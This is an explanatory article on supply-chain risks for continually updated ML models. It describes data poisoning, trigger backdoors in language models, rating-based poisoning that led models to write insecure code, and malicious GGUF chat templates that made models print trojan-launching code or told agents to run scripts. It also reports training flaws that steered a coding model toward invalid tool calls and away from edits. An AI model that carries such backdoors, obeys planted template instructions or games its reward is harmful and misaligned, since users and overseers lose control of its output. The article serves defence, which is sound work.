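# Supply-chain security for machine-learning models and datasets that are updated by continual learning

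## Models, datasets and updates as supplied components

The supply chain of a machine-learning system consists of the trained models, training data, and supporting files and code that someone other than its operator made. Supply-chain security aims to keep attackers from using these parts to change what the system does. Ordinary software has the same problem, since nearly every program relies on libraries that other people wrote. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems inherit those weaknesses and add new dependencies, including models trained by third parties and data that has been collected and scored.

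A component is a model, adapter, dataset or accompanying file that one party makes and another builds into its system. The supplier delivers it, and the adopter decides whether to use it. An update is any new version of a component, whether it brings new training data, new weights or only a changed accompanying file. A company can be both an adopter and a supplier. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model of May 2026 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor therefore adopted Moonshot's model and supplies its own to every business whose programmers use the editor.

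### What the supply chain contains

Even a modest system can have many parts. Suppose that a company runs a coding assistant. It began with a base model, meaning a version that the company already trusts and compares any update against. Every week an outside supplier sends a fine-tune, which is the base model trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Part of that data comes from the public web and part from users' ratings of the assistant's answers.

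| Part | What it is | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A trained network, stored as a file of weights: the numbers that fix how it turns input into output | The version the company tested and trusts |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights (LoRA is a common kind) that changes a base model without replacing it | In some weeks the supplier sends one instead of a full fine-tune |
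| Dataset | The examples that training runs on | Code, and questions about code, from the web |
| Labels | Answers or scores attached to the examples | Users' ratings |
| Tokeniser | A file that cuts text into the pieces the model processes | Comes with the base model |
| Chat template | A file that arranges instructions, questions and answers into the model's input | Comes with the base model; the supplier may revise it |
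| Training code | The program that reads the data and adjusts the weights | The supplier's scripts and open-source libraries |

When a supplier of ordinary software sends a new version, the adopter can, at least in principle, read the changed lines. They cannot review a fine-tuned model this way, because its behaviour depends on its weights and reading any single weight reveals almost nothing. The model that Cursor trained has about a trillion weights.

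Training data is the closest thing a machine-learning model has to source code. Training derives the model's rules from examples, so whoever chooses the examples partly determines what the model does. The comparison is imperfect because a training example changes many weights slightly and its effect depends on the other examples, which usually makes that effect harder to locate than the effect of a line of code. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, add that large networks have enough capacity to memorise odd or malicious samples without getting noticeably worse on normal ones. Good scores on ordinary tests therefore don't rule out that a model has memorised malicious samples.

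Reading all the data isn't feasible either, even for a small update. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned a small model on around 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To read them all in a forty-hour week, a reviewer would have about 0.7 seconds for each.

Sharing makes these risks more serious. An early report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the field's shared tools, pretrained models and datasets to a well that everybody draws from, because one contaminated model can contaminate every system that developers build from it.

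### Continual learning

Models become outdated because, as *When to Review* (2026) notes, facts change and software ecosystems evolve. For example, a coding assistant trained before this year's version of a library was released will give advice suited to last year's. Retraining from scratch would fix this, but *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes it as too expensive to repeat often. Continual learning is a cheaper method that trains a model on data arriving in sequence, starting each time from the previous version.

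Chen and colleagues describe a series of tasks numbered 1 to T. Each task has its own training set, and the inputs of one task follow a different statistical distribution from those of the next. The aim is a single set of weights that keeps the total error over all T tasks low. At step t, however, the trainer often has only the newest dataset. Training then lowers the error on the new examples without limiting the error on the old ones.

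Each week, the coding assistant's supplier trains the previous week's weights on a batch of new code and ratings, then sends out the updated model. The new version handles the new library well, but it may have lost a skill that the update wasn't meant to change, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Marek and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with two million weights, on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

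*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted remedy for forgetting. The trainer mixes stored or generated examples from earlier training into the later training. Storing examples takes space and can raise privacy problems. Marek and colleagues avoided storing them. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current model, used it to generate examples of the old tasks, and trained on those alongside the new data. This eliminated forgetting in the four-task experiment.

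Regularisation, in its basic form, penalises moving the new weights away from the old ones, often most strictly for the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Marek and colleagues used a related method that penalises changes in the model's predictions on replay data and leaves the weights free to move. In the Verilog experiment, plain fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty almost eliminated that loss, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another developer's public training data. Training on that developer's text without the penalty caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning.

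A trainer can also freeze the old weights and put the new learning into an adapter. The adapter's weights still take part in computing the answers, so an adopter who receives only an adapter has no guarantee that the old behaviour survives. Chen and colleagues credit such designs with the potential for almost no forgetting, but when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA, an adapter method, learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

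Forgetting is sometimes unavoidable. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million weights on so much text that it had little capacity left, and it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models with spare capacity did much better. Because ordinary training can cause such losses, an adopter who finds an unexpected change in a new version cannot conclude that somebody attacked it. The losses can also be hard to see. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites measurements in which average accuracy stayed stable while accuracy on individual examples fell sharply, so a steady average does not show that nothing changed.

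### Four ways of updating

Developers keep models current in four main ways, which they often combine. For security, the methods differ in how many people can influence the material and how much time there is to inspect it.

Periodic retraining is the slowest way to update a model. The developer assembles a dataset, trains a new version and releases it under a new name. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most language-model providers work this way, using fixed datasets or paid labellers and releasing a new model every few months. This schedule leaves time for testing.

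Suppliers decide how often to deliver fine-tunes and adapters, which arrive weekly for the coding assistant. The adopter often receives the weights without the training data. Even for open models, whose weights anyone can download, developers mostly do not release the original training data.

Developers use fresh web data for continual pre-training, which trains a model on new, unlabelled text to update its general knowledge. Almost anyone who can publish a web page can influence this data.

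Learning from user feedback is the fastest kind of update, and Cursor has published unusual detail about how it does this. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and in 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the training described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

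In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, extended the method to Composer, the model that writes and edits code on request. The cycle began with billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turned users' reactions into rewards, adjusted all the model's weights accordingly, and tested the new version for lost abilities. If the results were good, the company deployed it. The cycle took about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

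Flaws in Cursor's training feedback also changed the model's behaviour without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model was therefore never penalised for invalid calls, and training pushed it towards making them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Another flaw made the reward higher for asking the user a question than for attempting a risky edit. The share of sessions with edits fell until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward. Someone who deliberately manipulates the feedback may be able to change a model's behaviour as much as these accidental flaws did.

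That five-hour cycle dates from early 2026. By July, SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the two had jointly trained a larger model, Grok 4.5. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record developers working with AI agents, so users' behaviour in the editor now also helps train a general model used outside it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and drift

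Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change the trained model. Someone might publish hundreds of programming answers recommending an outdated, weak encryption method, hoping that the coding assistant will learn to recommend it in its next fine-tune. Vassilev and colleagues call this data poisoning and use model poisoning for attacks that alter the model directly. Zhao and colleagues classify poisoning by whether it aims to make a model worse in general (untargeted), spoil its answers on chosen inputs (targeted), or plant a backdoor.

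A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the standard example, a poisoned image classifier labels pictures correctly unless they contain a small white square, the trigger, in which case it returns whatever label the attacker chose. In a coding assistant, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in a comment, and the hidden behaviour could be leaving out a security check in the code that follows. The attacker needs a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, or users would notice the behaviour and report it. Because the trigger is rare, ordinary testing is also likely to miss the backdoor.

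Drift is non-malicious change over time in the data a model encounters. For example, after a popular library renames a function, users' questions and the code on the web can look different within a month. Training on the new data changes the model, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies of several other governments, associates continuous learning and fine-tuning with a higher risk that a model's behaviour will shift over time. Drift matters to security because it can hide an attack. Any change would be suspicious from a supplier that normally sends the same weights every week, but when a supplier updates its model to keep up with drift, its customers expect the weights to change each time.

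### Who the attacker may be

A malicious supplier has the most power because it controls the data, the training code and the finished weights. It can deliver a model that does what the adopter ordered but also contains hidden malicious behavior. An attacker who breaks into an honest supplier's systems may gain similar power, and is in one way harder to guard against because the supplier's good reputation and past record are genuine.

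Other attackers never touch the weights. Anyone who can write to a data source can try to poison it, for example by editing a public page or contributing to a code repository. Vassilev and colleagues describe a less obvious route. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker can buy a listed domain that has become available and replace its content without changing the list. Such an attacker controls only a small part of the data and usually cannot see the rest.

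Ordinary users have the least access, with only an account, a text box and a rating button. But if the system trains on feedback, they can use each of these to influence the training data. Because one user's ratings are a tiny share of the total, an attacker would probably want many accounts, or a topic so narrow that few others rate responses about it.

These attackers can also reach the adopter through an honest supplier. If a poisoned web page ends up in that supplier's data, the supplier will train its weekly fine-tune on it and vouch for the result, unaware of the poisoning. The adopter therefore can't rule out an attacker's influence on an update by confirming who sent it.

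### The decision about each update

Every week, the company with the coding assistant has to decide whether an update does anything security-relevant beyond what it was supposed to do. This is called update review. To do it, the company needs a brief, which is a short written statement of the intended change, such as "supports version 4 of the library; no change to how the assistant handles passwords". The lineage, a record of the data, earlier models and training steps used to make a version, also helps.

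Any check the company applies will sometimes flag a harmless update. The share of harmless updates that a check flags is its false positive rate, and the rate the company can tolerate depends on how often updates come. At a 5% rate, weekly harmless updates would produce two or three false alarms a year. Harmless updates every five hours would produce nearly ninety, and the engineers would have less than five hours to investigate each one before the next version was ready.

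## How a changed component reaches a system already approved

When the company with the coding assistant approves an update, its engineers have checked one specific set of files. If its servers fetch the model by name, the supplier can later put different files under that name. Training data specified as a list of web pages has a similar weakness, because the pages can change after the list is approved. In both cases, the approval stays on record although nobody has checked what the system now uses.

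### A name that points to the latest version

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. Each model has a repository, a folder whose owner can replace the files at any time. Each saved state of the repository, called a commit, has its own identifier. A program can request a specific commit and get the same files each time, or give only the repository's name and get whatever the owner uploaded last.

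Requesting an exact version is called pinning. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) list failure to pin a model's version among nine recurring poor coding practices. They found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of the 692 open-source projects they analysed.

In November 2026 an attacker exploited this freedom to replace files. On 22 November a new account named Mir2k created 14 repositories on Hugging Face. Twelve were empty and named after models people were expecting, such as the next version of a popular series, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two were for models that the account advertised as "uncensored". The account uploaded one of these models that day and the other on 24 November.

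Both models were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the chat template into a single file for people who run models on their own computers. The security researcher Düzgün explained in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that programs loading such a file read only the parts listed in its header. Mir2k had added a Windows program after the last of the weights, outside those parts. This program was a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control a computer, and it could also steal passwords and record what the user typed. At this stage nothing would start it, the chat template was clean, and the model answered normally.

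On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the chat template in both files but did not change the weights. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that the account did this twice, about nine hours apart. The new template contained an instruction, hidden from the user, for the model to begin every reply with a line of code. Running that line would start the hidden program, but loading the model would not.

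Anyone who downloaded a model on 25 November has the trojan without the instruction that leads a user to run it. An engineer who read the template that day would have found nothing wrong with it. If the engineer had then approved the repository by name, the company's next download would have included the new template.

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found 5 malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the following day. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of these. The other three came from an account called timdedid, and their templates were written to make AI agents download and run a script. Düzgün's title refers to "victims", but the site's counter records downloads, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Faisal wrote that the count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories,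 but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another distribution site, on 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

Five malicious models amount to about one repository in 650,000, so such attacks seem to be rare. But Düzgün's method checks for suspicious templates and stray bytes without running the models, so the count leaves out any backdoor trained into the weights. The count also covers only a single day. On 25 November, the Mir2k templates would have passed, but the method would still have caught the files because of the added program. Antivirus software did not flag the live files.

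Mir2k abused the channel that delivers updates. Nobody trained anything between the harmless-looking version and the harmful one, so this was not continual learning, and comparing the old and new weights would have shown no difference. The case still matters for continual learning because suppliers send retrained models through the same channel.

The company can protect itself by approving an exact version rather than a name. KIberblick advises recording the commit and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and checking each new version again. The record has to cover every file because some formats keep the template separate from the weights, and a company that recorded only the hash of the weights would miss an edit to the template. In GGUF, both are in the same file, so editing the template changes that file's hash.

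The engineers also need to inspect the file they downloaded, not the repository's web page. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025), which described poisoned chat templates, warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

A company that pins a file gets no improvements until somebody has reviewed the next version, and it keeps any flaws the file had on the day of the check. Pinning Mir2k's model on 25 November would have avoided the edited template but kept the trojan.

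### Web pages that change after somebody lists them

The publishers of many large image datasets distribute only web addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users may download the images years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls tampering during this interval split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

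"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how much of ten datasets, each distributed as a list of image URLs, an attacker could control by buying lapsed web domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. Even newly released lists were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains, which would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

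Shares this small can be enough to compromise a model. Carlini and colleagues also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset, and a model trained on that copy misidentified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. To find out whether people still downloaded the old lists, the team bought several lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

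They found no evidence that anyone had done this. In a dataset whose original images they had, one domain had both a new owner and different images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements.

On sites that anyone can edit, a malicious change can also enter the training data even if it is later reverted. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers revert vandalism, but about a third of reversions take more than an hour, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. Because the program worked through the articles in a predictable order, an attacker could predict when it would reach an article and edit the article just before then. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could affect 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, and a median of 8.2% for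 the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they expected that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Carlini and colleagues asked the publishers of the ten datasets to provide a hash for every image, so that a download tool can discard any image that has changed. Six now do, but three datasets released after the team first published its results still lacked hashes. Strict checking also discards usable images, because harmless resizing or recompression changes a hash. Of 3.3 million images listed in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched the originals. A tool that required an exact match would discard about 62% of the surviving images.

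For Wikipedia, the team proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism in time, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from four countries still call both kinds of attack viable threats. They consider general web crawls even riskier because users have no trusted original to compare a page against.

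More recent research examines what an attacker can add to other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely it is that a public comment will end up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. To avoid harming real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of the pages and ran these through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and filtering then kept 5.5% of what was left:

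0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so an attacker could reach more documents through website comments than by controlling all of Wikipedia. The real share reachable through comments may be lower, because some sites that show comments also block automated posting, and other developers filter differently. Online advertisements would not work for an attacker, because the crawlers' text does not include them.

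An attacker who gets data into the training set also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over its rival. In the largest model, the highest dose of these comments raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary training to follow instructions.

An edit can influence a model without breaking any rules. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how Wikipedia edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates influenced language models. The edits were factual and survived normal editorial review, so they were not the kind of edit a vandalism filter is designed to remove.

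Each download of web pages for the coding assistant creates a new version of the dataset, even when the list of addresses is the same. The company sees only the resulting weights, so the supplier has to check the pages. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added user text as a higher risk. The supplier would then not have to reread everything, but it would have to compare the copies at every download.

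### Ratings from users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could change a model for everybody when the model is trained on users' ratings. Such training seems safe because one person's ratings are a small part of the total and users can rate only what the model writes.

The simulated attacker has an ordinary account and no access to the training system. The attacker rates the desired answer up and the normal one down. This works only if the model can be led to give the desired answer sometimes, because the attacker can't upvote it otherwise. If the supplier trains on those ratings, the model may start to give the desired answer to other people who ask in the usual way.

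In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One aim was to make the model treat a nonexistent animal as real. After the training, the rate at which it picked the false statement in two-option questions rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

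The most important result for a coding assistant was that 60% of the trained model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks switched off the security check that a program is talking to the genuine server. The model's scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

Adding ordinary ratings did not reliably stop the attack. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share. They suspect this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and do little to push it back.

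It is unclear how far these results generalize, because on a service as busy as Cursor's Tab, 100 ratings could be a far smaller share of the total than in any of the experiments.

The attack was also much weaker when the model had to state facts in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think unsafe code was easier to plant because the model already knew how to write it and only had to learn to prefer it. If they are right, coding assistants are more exposed than the weak results on facts suggest. But the experiments used small open models and simulated feedback, and a commercial service may have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

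The company with the coding assistant would see a new version with steady scores, but probably not the ratings, some of which may come from staff at the supplier's other customers. In their joint guidance, the NSA and its partners call for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. If the supplier retrains several times a day, somebody has to examine the new ratings and test the assistant's security-related answers just as often, because approving the rating system when the company signs the contract does not cover later ratings.

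### Approved parts in a new combination

A system can also change when nobody has altered any of its parts. When a model uses an adapter, for example, its output depends on the sum of the adapter's contribution and the base model's.

Suppose a unit in the network becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1. When the supplier tested the adapter on the previous base model with a certain question, the model contributed 0.1 and the adapter added 0.6, so the total was 0.7 and the unit stayed inactive. When the company tested the new base model alone with the same question, the model contributed 0.6 and the unit also stayed inactive. When the company puts the adapter on the new base model, the total is 1.2 and the unit becomes active. Both tests were accurate, but neither covered the combination the company now runs.

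A dataset can pass a check and still cause harm later for a similar reason. Training starts from the existing weights, so examples that did no harm to last month's model may harm this month's. Graf and colleagues also cite earlier work by others in which malicious behaviour emerged from training data that looked harmless. Reading such examples one at a time would probably not reveal the problem.

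The November attacks also relied on combinations. Mir2k's hidden program could not start without the edited template, and the line of code that the template made the model print was useless without the program. The timdedid templates could do damage only if the model obeyed them and the agent had permission to run commands, as KIberblick points out. A company might therefore approve such a model for a chat window, where the hidden instruction has no effect. Months later, it could make the model dangerous without changing any file, by connecting it to an agent with more permissions.

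Testing every possible combination soon becomes impractical, because four base models, five adapters and three chat templates make 60 combinations. The company needs to test only the combination it is about to run, but it must retest whenever any part changes, and it may not know when one does. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 developers who build applications on other people's models and found that 31.4% trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Developers who stop at the parent could miss a change further back, such as a supplier's switch to a different original model.

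The company's approval should therefore name the exact version of every part that runs together, as well as what the assembled system may do.

### What the company would have to check again

For the coding assistant, each route needs a different check, and the supplier has to run some of the checks because the company never receives the data.

| Route | Who can make the change | What the company sees | What somebody has to check again |
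|---|---|---|---|
| The servers fetch the latest version by name | The supplier, or anyone who takes over its account | The same model name and mostly normal answers | Every file in the new version, including the chat template, before the servers load it |
| Web pages change between listing and download, or just before a snapshot | Page owners, buyers of lapsed domains, people who edit or comment on pages | New weights from the supplier; any list of sources may look the same | The pages themselves, at every download; the supplier has to do this |
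| Users' ratings become training data | Anyone with an account, including other customers' staff | New weights and steady average scores | The new ratings (by the supplier) and the assistant's security-related answers, after every round of training |
| Approved parts run together for the first time | The supplier of any part, or the company itself | A list of parts that each passed a check | The assembled system, whenever a part or a permission changes |

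## What poisoned data does over a series of updates

If a supplier trains a model on one poisoned batch, the result carries into every later version, because each version starts from the previous one's weights. The batch can also damage skills the model learned earlier. Later batches may worsen the harm or gradually undo it. An experiment that trains a model once and tests it immediately can't show any of this, so some researchers poison one batch in a sequence and track the model through the rest. Most of their models are image classifiers or small language models, far smaller than a commercial coding assistant.

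### Damage to earlier and later skills

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained image classifiers on a sequence of batches, only one of which was poisoned. The simulated attacker supplied that batch, knew nothing about the others and had no access to the model. The attacker degraded images with a standard effect such as blurring but left their labels correct. The model stored no examples from earlier batches.

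In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five batches of two classes each. They blurred every training image of one class in the third batch. These images made up half of that batch and 10% of all the training images. To limit forgetting, they used a common regularisation method that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the previous version. Final accuracy across the ten classes fell from 60.5% to 46.0%, and much of the loss was in classes whose images were all clean.

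| How the model learned | Classes in earlier batches | Classes in later batches | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all the data at once | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| In sequence, with no stored examples | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
| In sequence, with 2,000 stored examples | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 79.1% → 71.3% |

The model trained on all the data at once lost accuracy only on the two classes in the poisoned batch, because it trained on clean images of the other eight throughout. The model trained in sequence had no other data to correct it while it learned from the blurred images. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that it learned to tell the two classes apart by their blur instead of by the objects, and that relying on blur then interfered with later learning.

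The team found similar losses on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, blurring every image in one batch of ten classes lowered final accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%. Blurring only half the classes in that batch, or 5% of all the training images, still lowered it to 39.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, blurring one batch of twenty classes lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%.

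This attack needs control of most of a batch. Blurring 80% of the images in half of the CIFAR-100 batch's classes did much less damage than blurring all of them. A company that supplies a whole week's data would have enough control, unlike someone who can edit only a few web pages. Continual learning makes such control easier to get, because a batch that is a tiny part of the model's total training data may still be all that it trains on that week.

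The supplier might not notice, because engineers often set aside part of a new batch for testing, and if the batch is poisoned, so are the test examples. In these experiments, accuracy on the set-aside images looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much lower. The coding assistant's supplier would need to test each fine-tune on questions from a source other than that week's data.

Poisoning one batch can also impair what a model learns from a later, clean batch. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) taught models one class at a time, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared poisoned and clean sequences for three continual-learning methods in 4,480 runs. In one attack, the images in the poisoned batch were labelled as a class that the model was due to learn later. After the model trained on clean images of that class, its accuracy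 on the class was up to 62% lower on MNIST and up to 40% lower on CIFAR-10 than in an unpoisoned sequence.

A second attack kept the labels and swapped the images. Without poisoning, accuracy on the later MNIST digit was between 61% and 100%, and the attack reduced it by up to 60%. On CIFAR-10 the effect on later classes was mixed, but forgetting rose to about 25% in the worst case. Both attacks altered the whole batch, roughly a tenth of the training images.

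Kluss and Bunzel also tried subtler changes to just under half of the images in a batch. These had small and inconsistent effects on the next batch, and in one case accuracy on it rose by over 20%. But subtle changes greatly reduced accuracy on the class that contained them. One method that normally scored above 80% on that class scored close to zero.

Two of the three methods replay stored examples, which limits the protection that Pawlak and colleagues found. Replay can help a model retain what it has already learned, but it can't correct false information about something the model has yet to learn. To exploit this, an attacker must know which topics the model will learn about later. This is usually hard, but less so for a coding assistant, because software projects often announce their next release months ahead.

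### Stored examples that are themselves poisoned

The 2,000 stored examples protected the earlier and later classes because they were clean. Pawlak and colleagues call a guarantee of clean stored examples unrealistic. They had one because they poisoned only one batch, but a supplier that saves examples from every batch will eventually save some from a poisoned one.

Suppose that one weekly batch of 10,000 examples includes 200 harmful ones. The supplier saves a random tenth of every batch, and each week it replays everything it has saved from earlier batches. About 20 of the harmful examples are saved. Ten weeks later, the model has trained on harmful examples about 400 times, 200 in the original week and about 20 in each week since, although the attacker did nothing after the first week. If the supplier then inspects only new data, it will not find the saved examples that are still doing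 harm.

It is unclear how much difference this makes in practice. Twenty examples repeated ten times may teach a model less than 200 different ones. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) states that replay retrains a backdoor over long periods, but does not measure this. It does show that a backdoor can leave normal performance nearly unchanged. In a system that looks for attacks in network traffic, the poisoned model scored 0.93 out of 1 on clean traffic, compared with 0.94 for the original.

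Generating old examples instead of storing them keeps the poisoned originals out of later training, but attackers can exploit differences between the original images and the generated ones. Pawlak and colleagues cite work by Kang, Shi and Zhang on such an attack, in which the model forgets more because a pattern in the originals is missing from the generated copies.

### Cleaning each batch before the model learns from it

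Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, tested a defence that assumes every batch may be poisoned, using batches in which 5% of the pictures were. An existing image model turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the defence uses these numbers to divide each class into two groups. Pictures that share a trigger tend to resemble one another, so the defence sets aside the more tightly packed group and trains on the other. It then proposes new labels for the pictures it set aside, and uses those whose new label seems consistent with the rest of that class. Each batch trains its own small module, which the system then freezes.

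On CIFAR-100, split into ten batches, the defended system classified 90.9% of clean pictures correctly, and the trigger worked on 0.07% of the pictures that contained it. DER++, a replay method, reached 33.0% accuracy, and the trigger worked 40.7% of the time.

Most of that difference in accuracy is unrelated to security. DER++ scored only 39.8% even when all the data was clean, and Lin and colleagues' system made six passes over its data while the others made one. Comparing their system with and without the cleaning is more informative. Averaged over three runs, cleaning reduced the trigger's success rate from 27.5% to 0.08%, while accuracy rose slightly from 89.9% to 91.2%.

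The undefended methods also differed widely. With ER-ACE, a replay method, the trigger worked on 0.84% of CIFAR-100 pictures but 52.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so replay alone evidently does not determine whether a backdoor works.

The defence relies on the poisoned pictures forming a distinct group within their class. If an attacker blurred every picture in the class, as Pawlak and colleagues did, there would be no clean group to keep, and the defence would probably miss the attack. Pawlak and colleagues' own check measures how strongly a batch changes the model's internal activity and restores the previous weights if the change looks abnormal. It caught 80% of the batches they had blurred completely and 60% of those they had half blurred. Setting its alarm level requires an early batch known to be clean.

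### How many poisoned documents are enough

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments with user ratings, the number of malicious ratings mattered much more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for poisoned documents with the backdoors tested, so a larger dataset gave no extra protection.

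They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the backdoor did not take hold. With 250 it did at every size, although the largest models read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

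420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

A check on the share of suspicious data could therefore miss an attack. If the coding assistant's weekly batch has 200,000 examples, 250 suspicious ones make up only 0.125% of it, and an alarm set at 1% would not go off until there were 2,000.

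However, 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team's other experiments in this early stage of training only made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this for backdoors that affect how a model acts as an agent. In models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, attacks using 250 poisoned documents had a 0% success rate after each stage of later training.

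The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor also varies in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs, a 4-billion-parameter model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. Both papers support the finding that the count matters more than the share, but their thresholds differ by a factor of about twenty, so a supplier can't assume that any single count is a safe limit.

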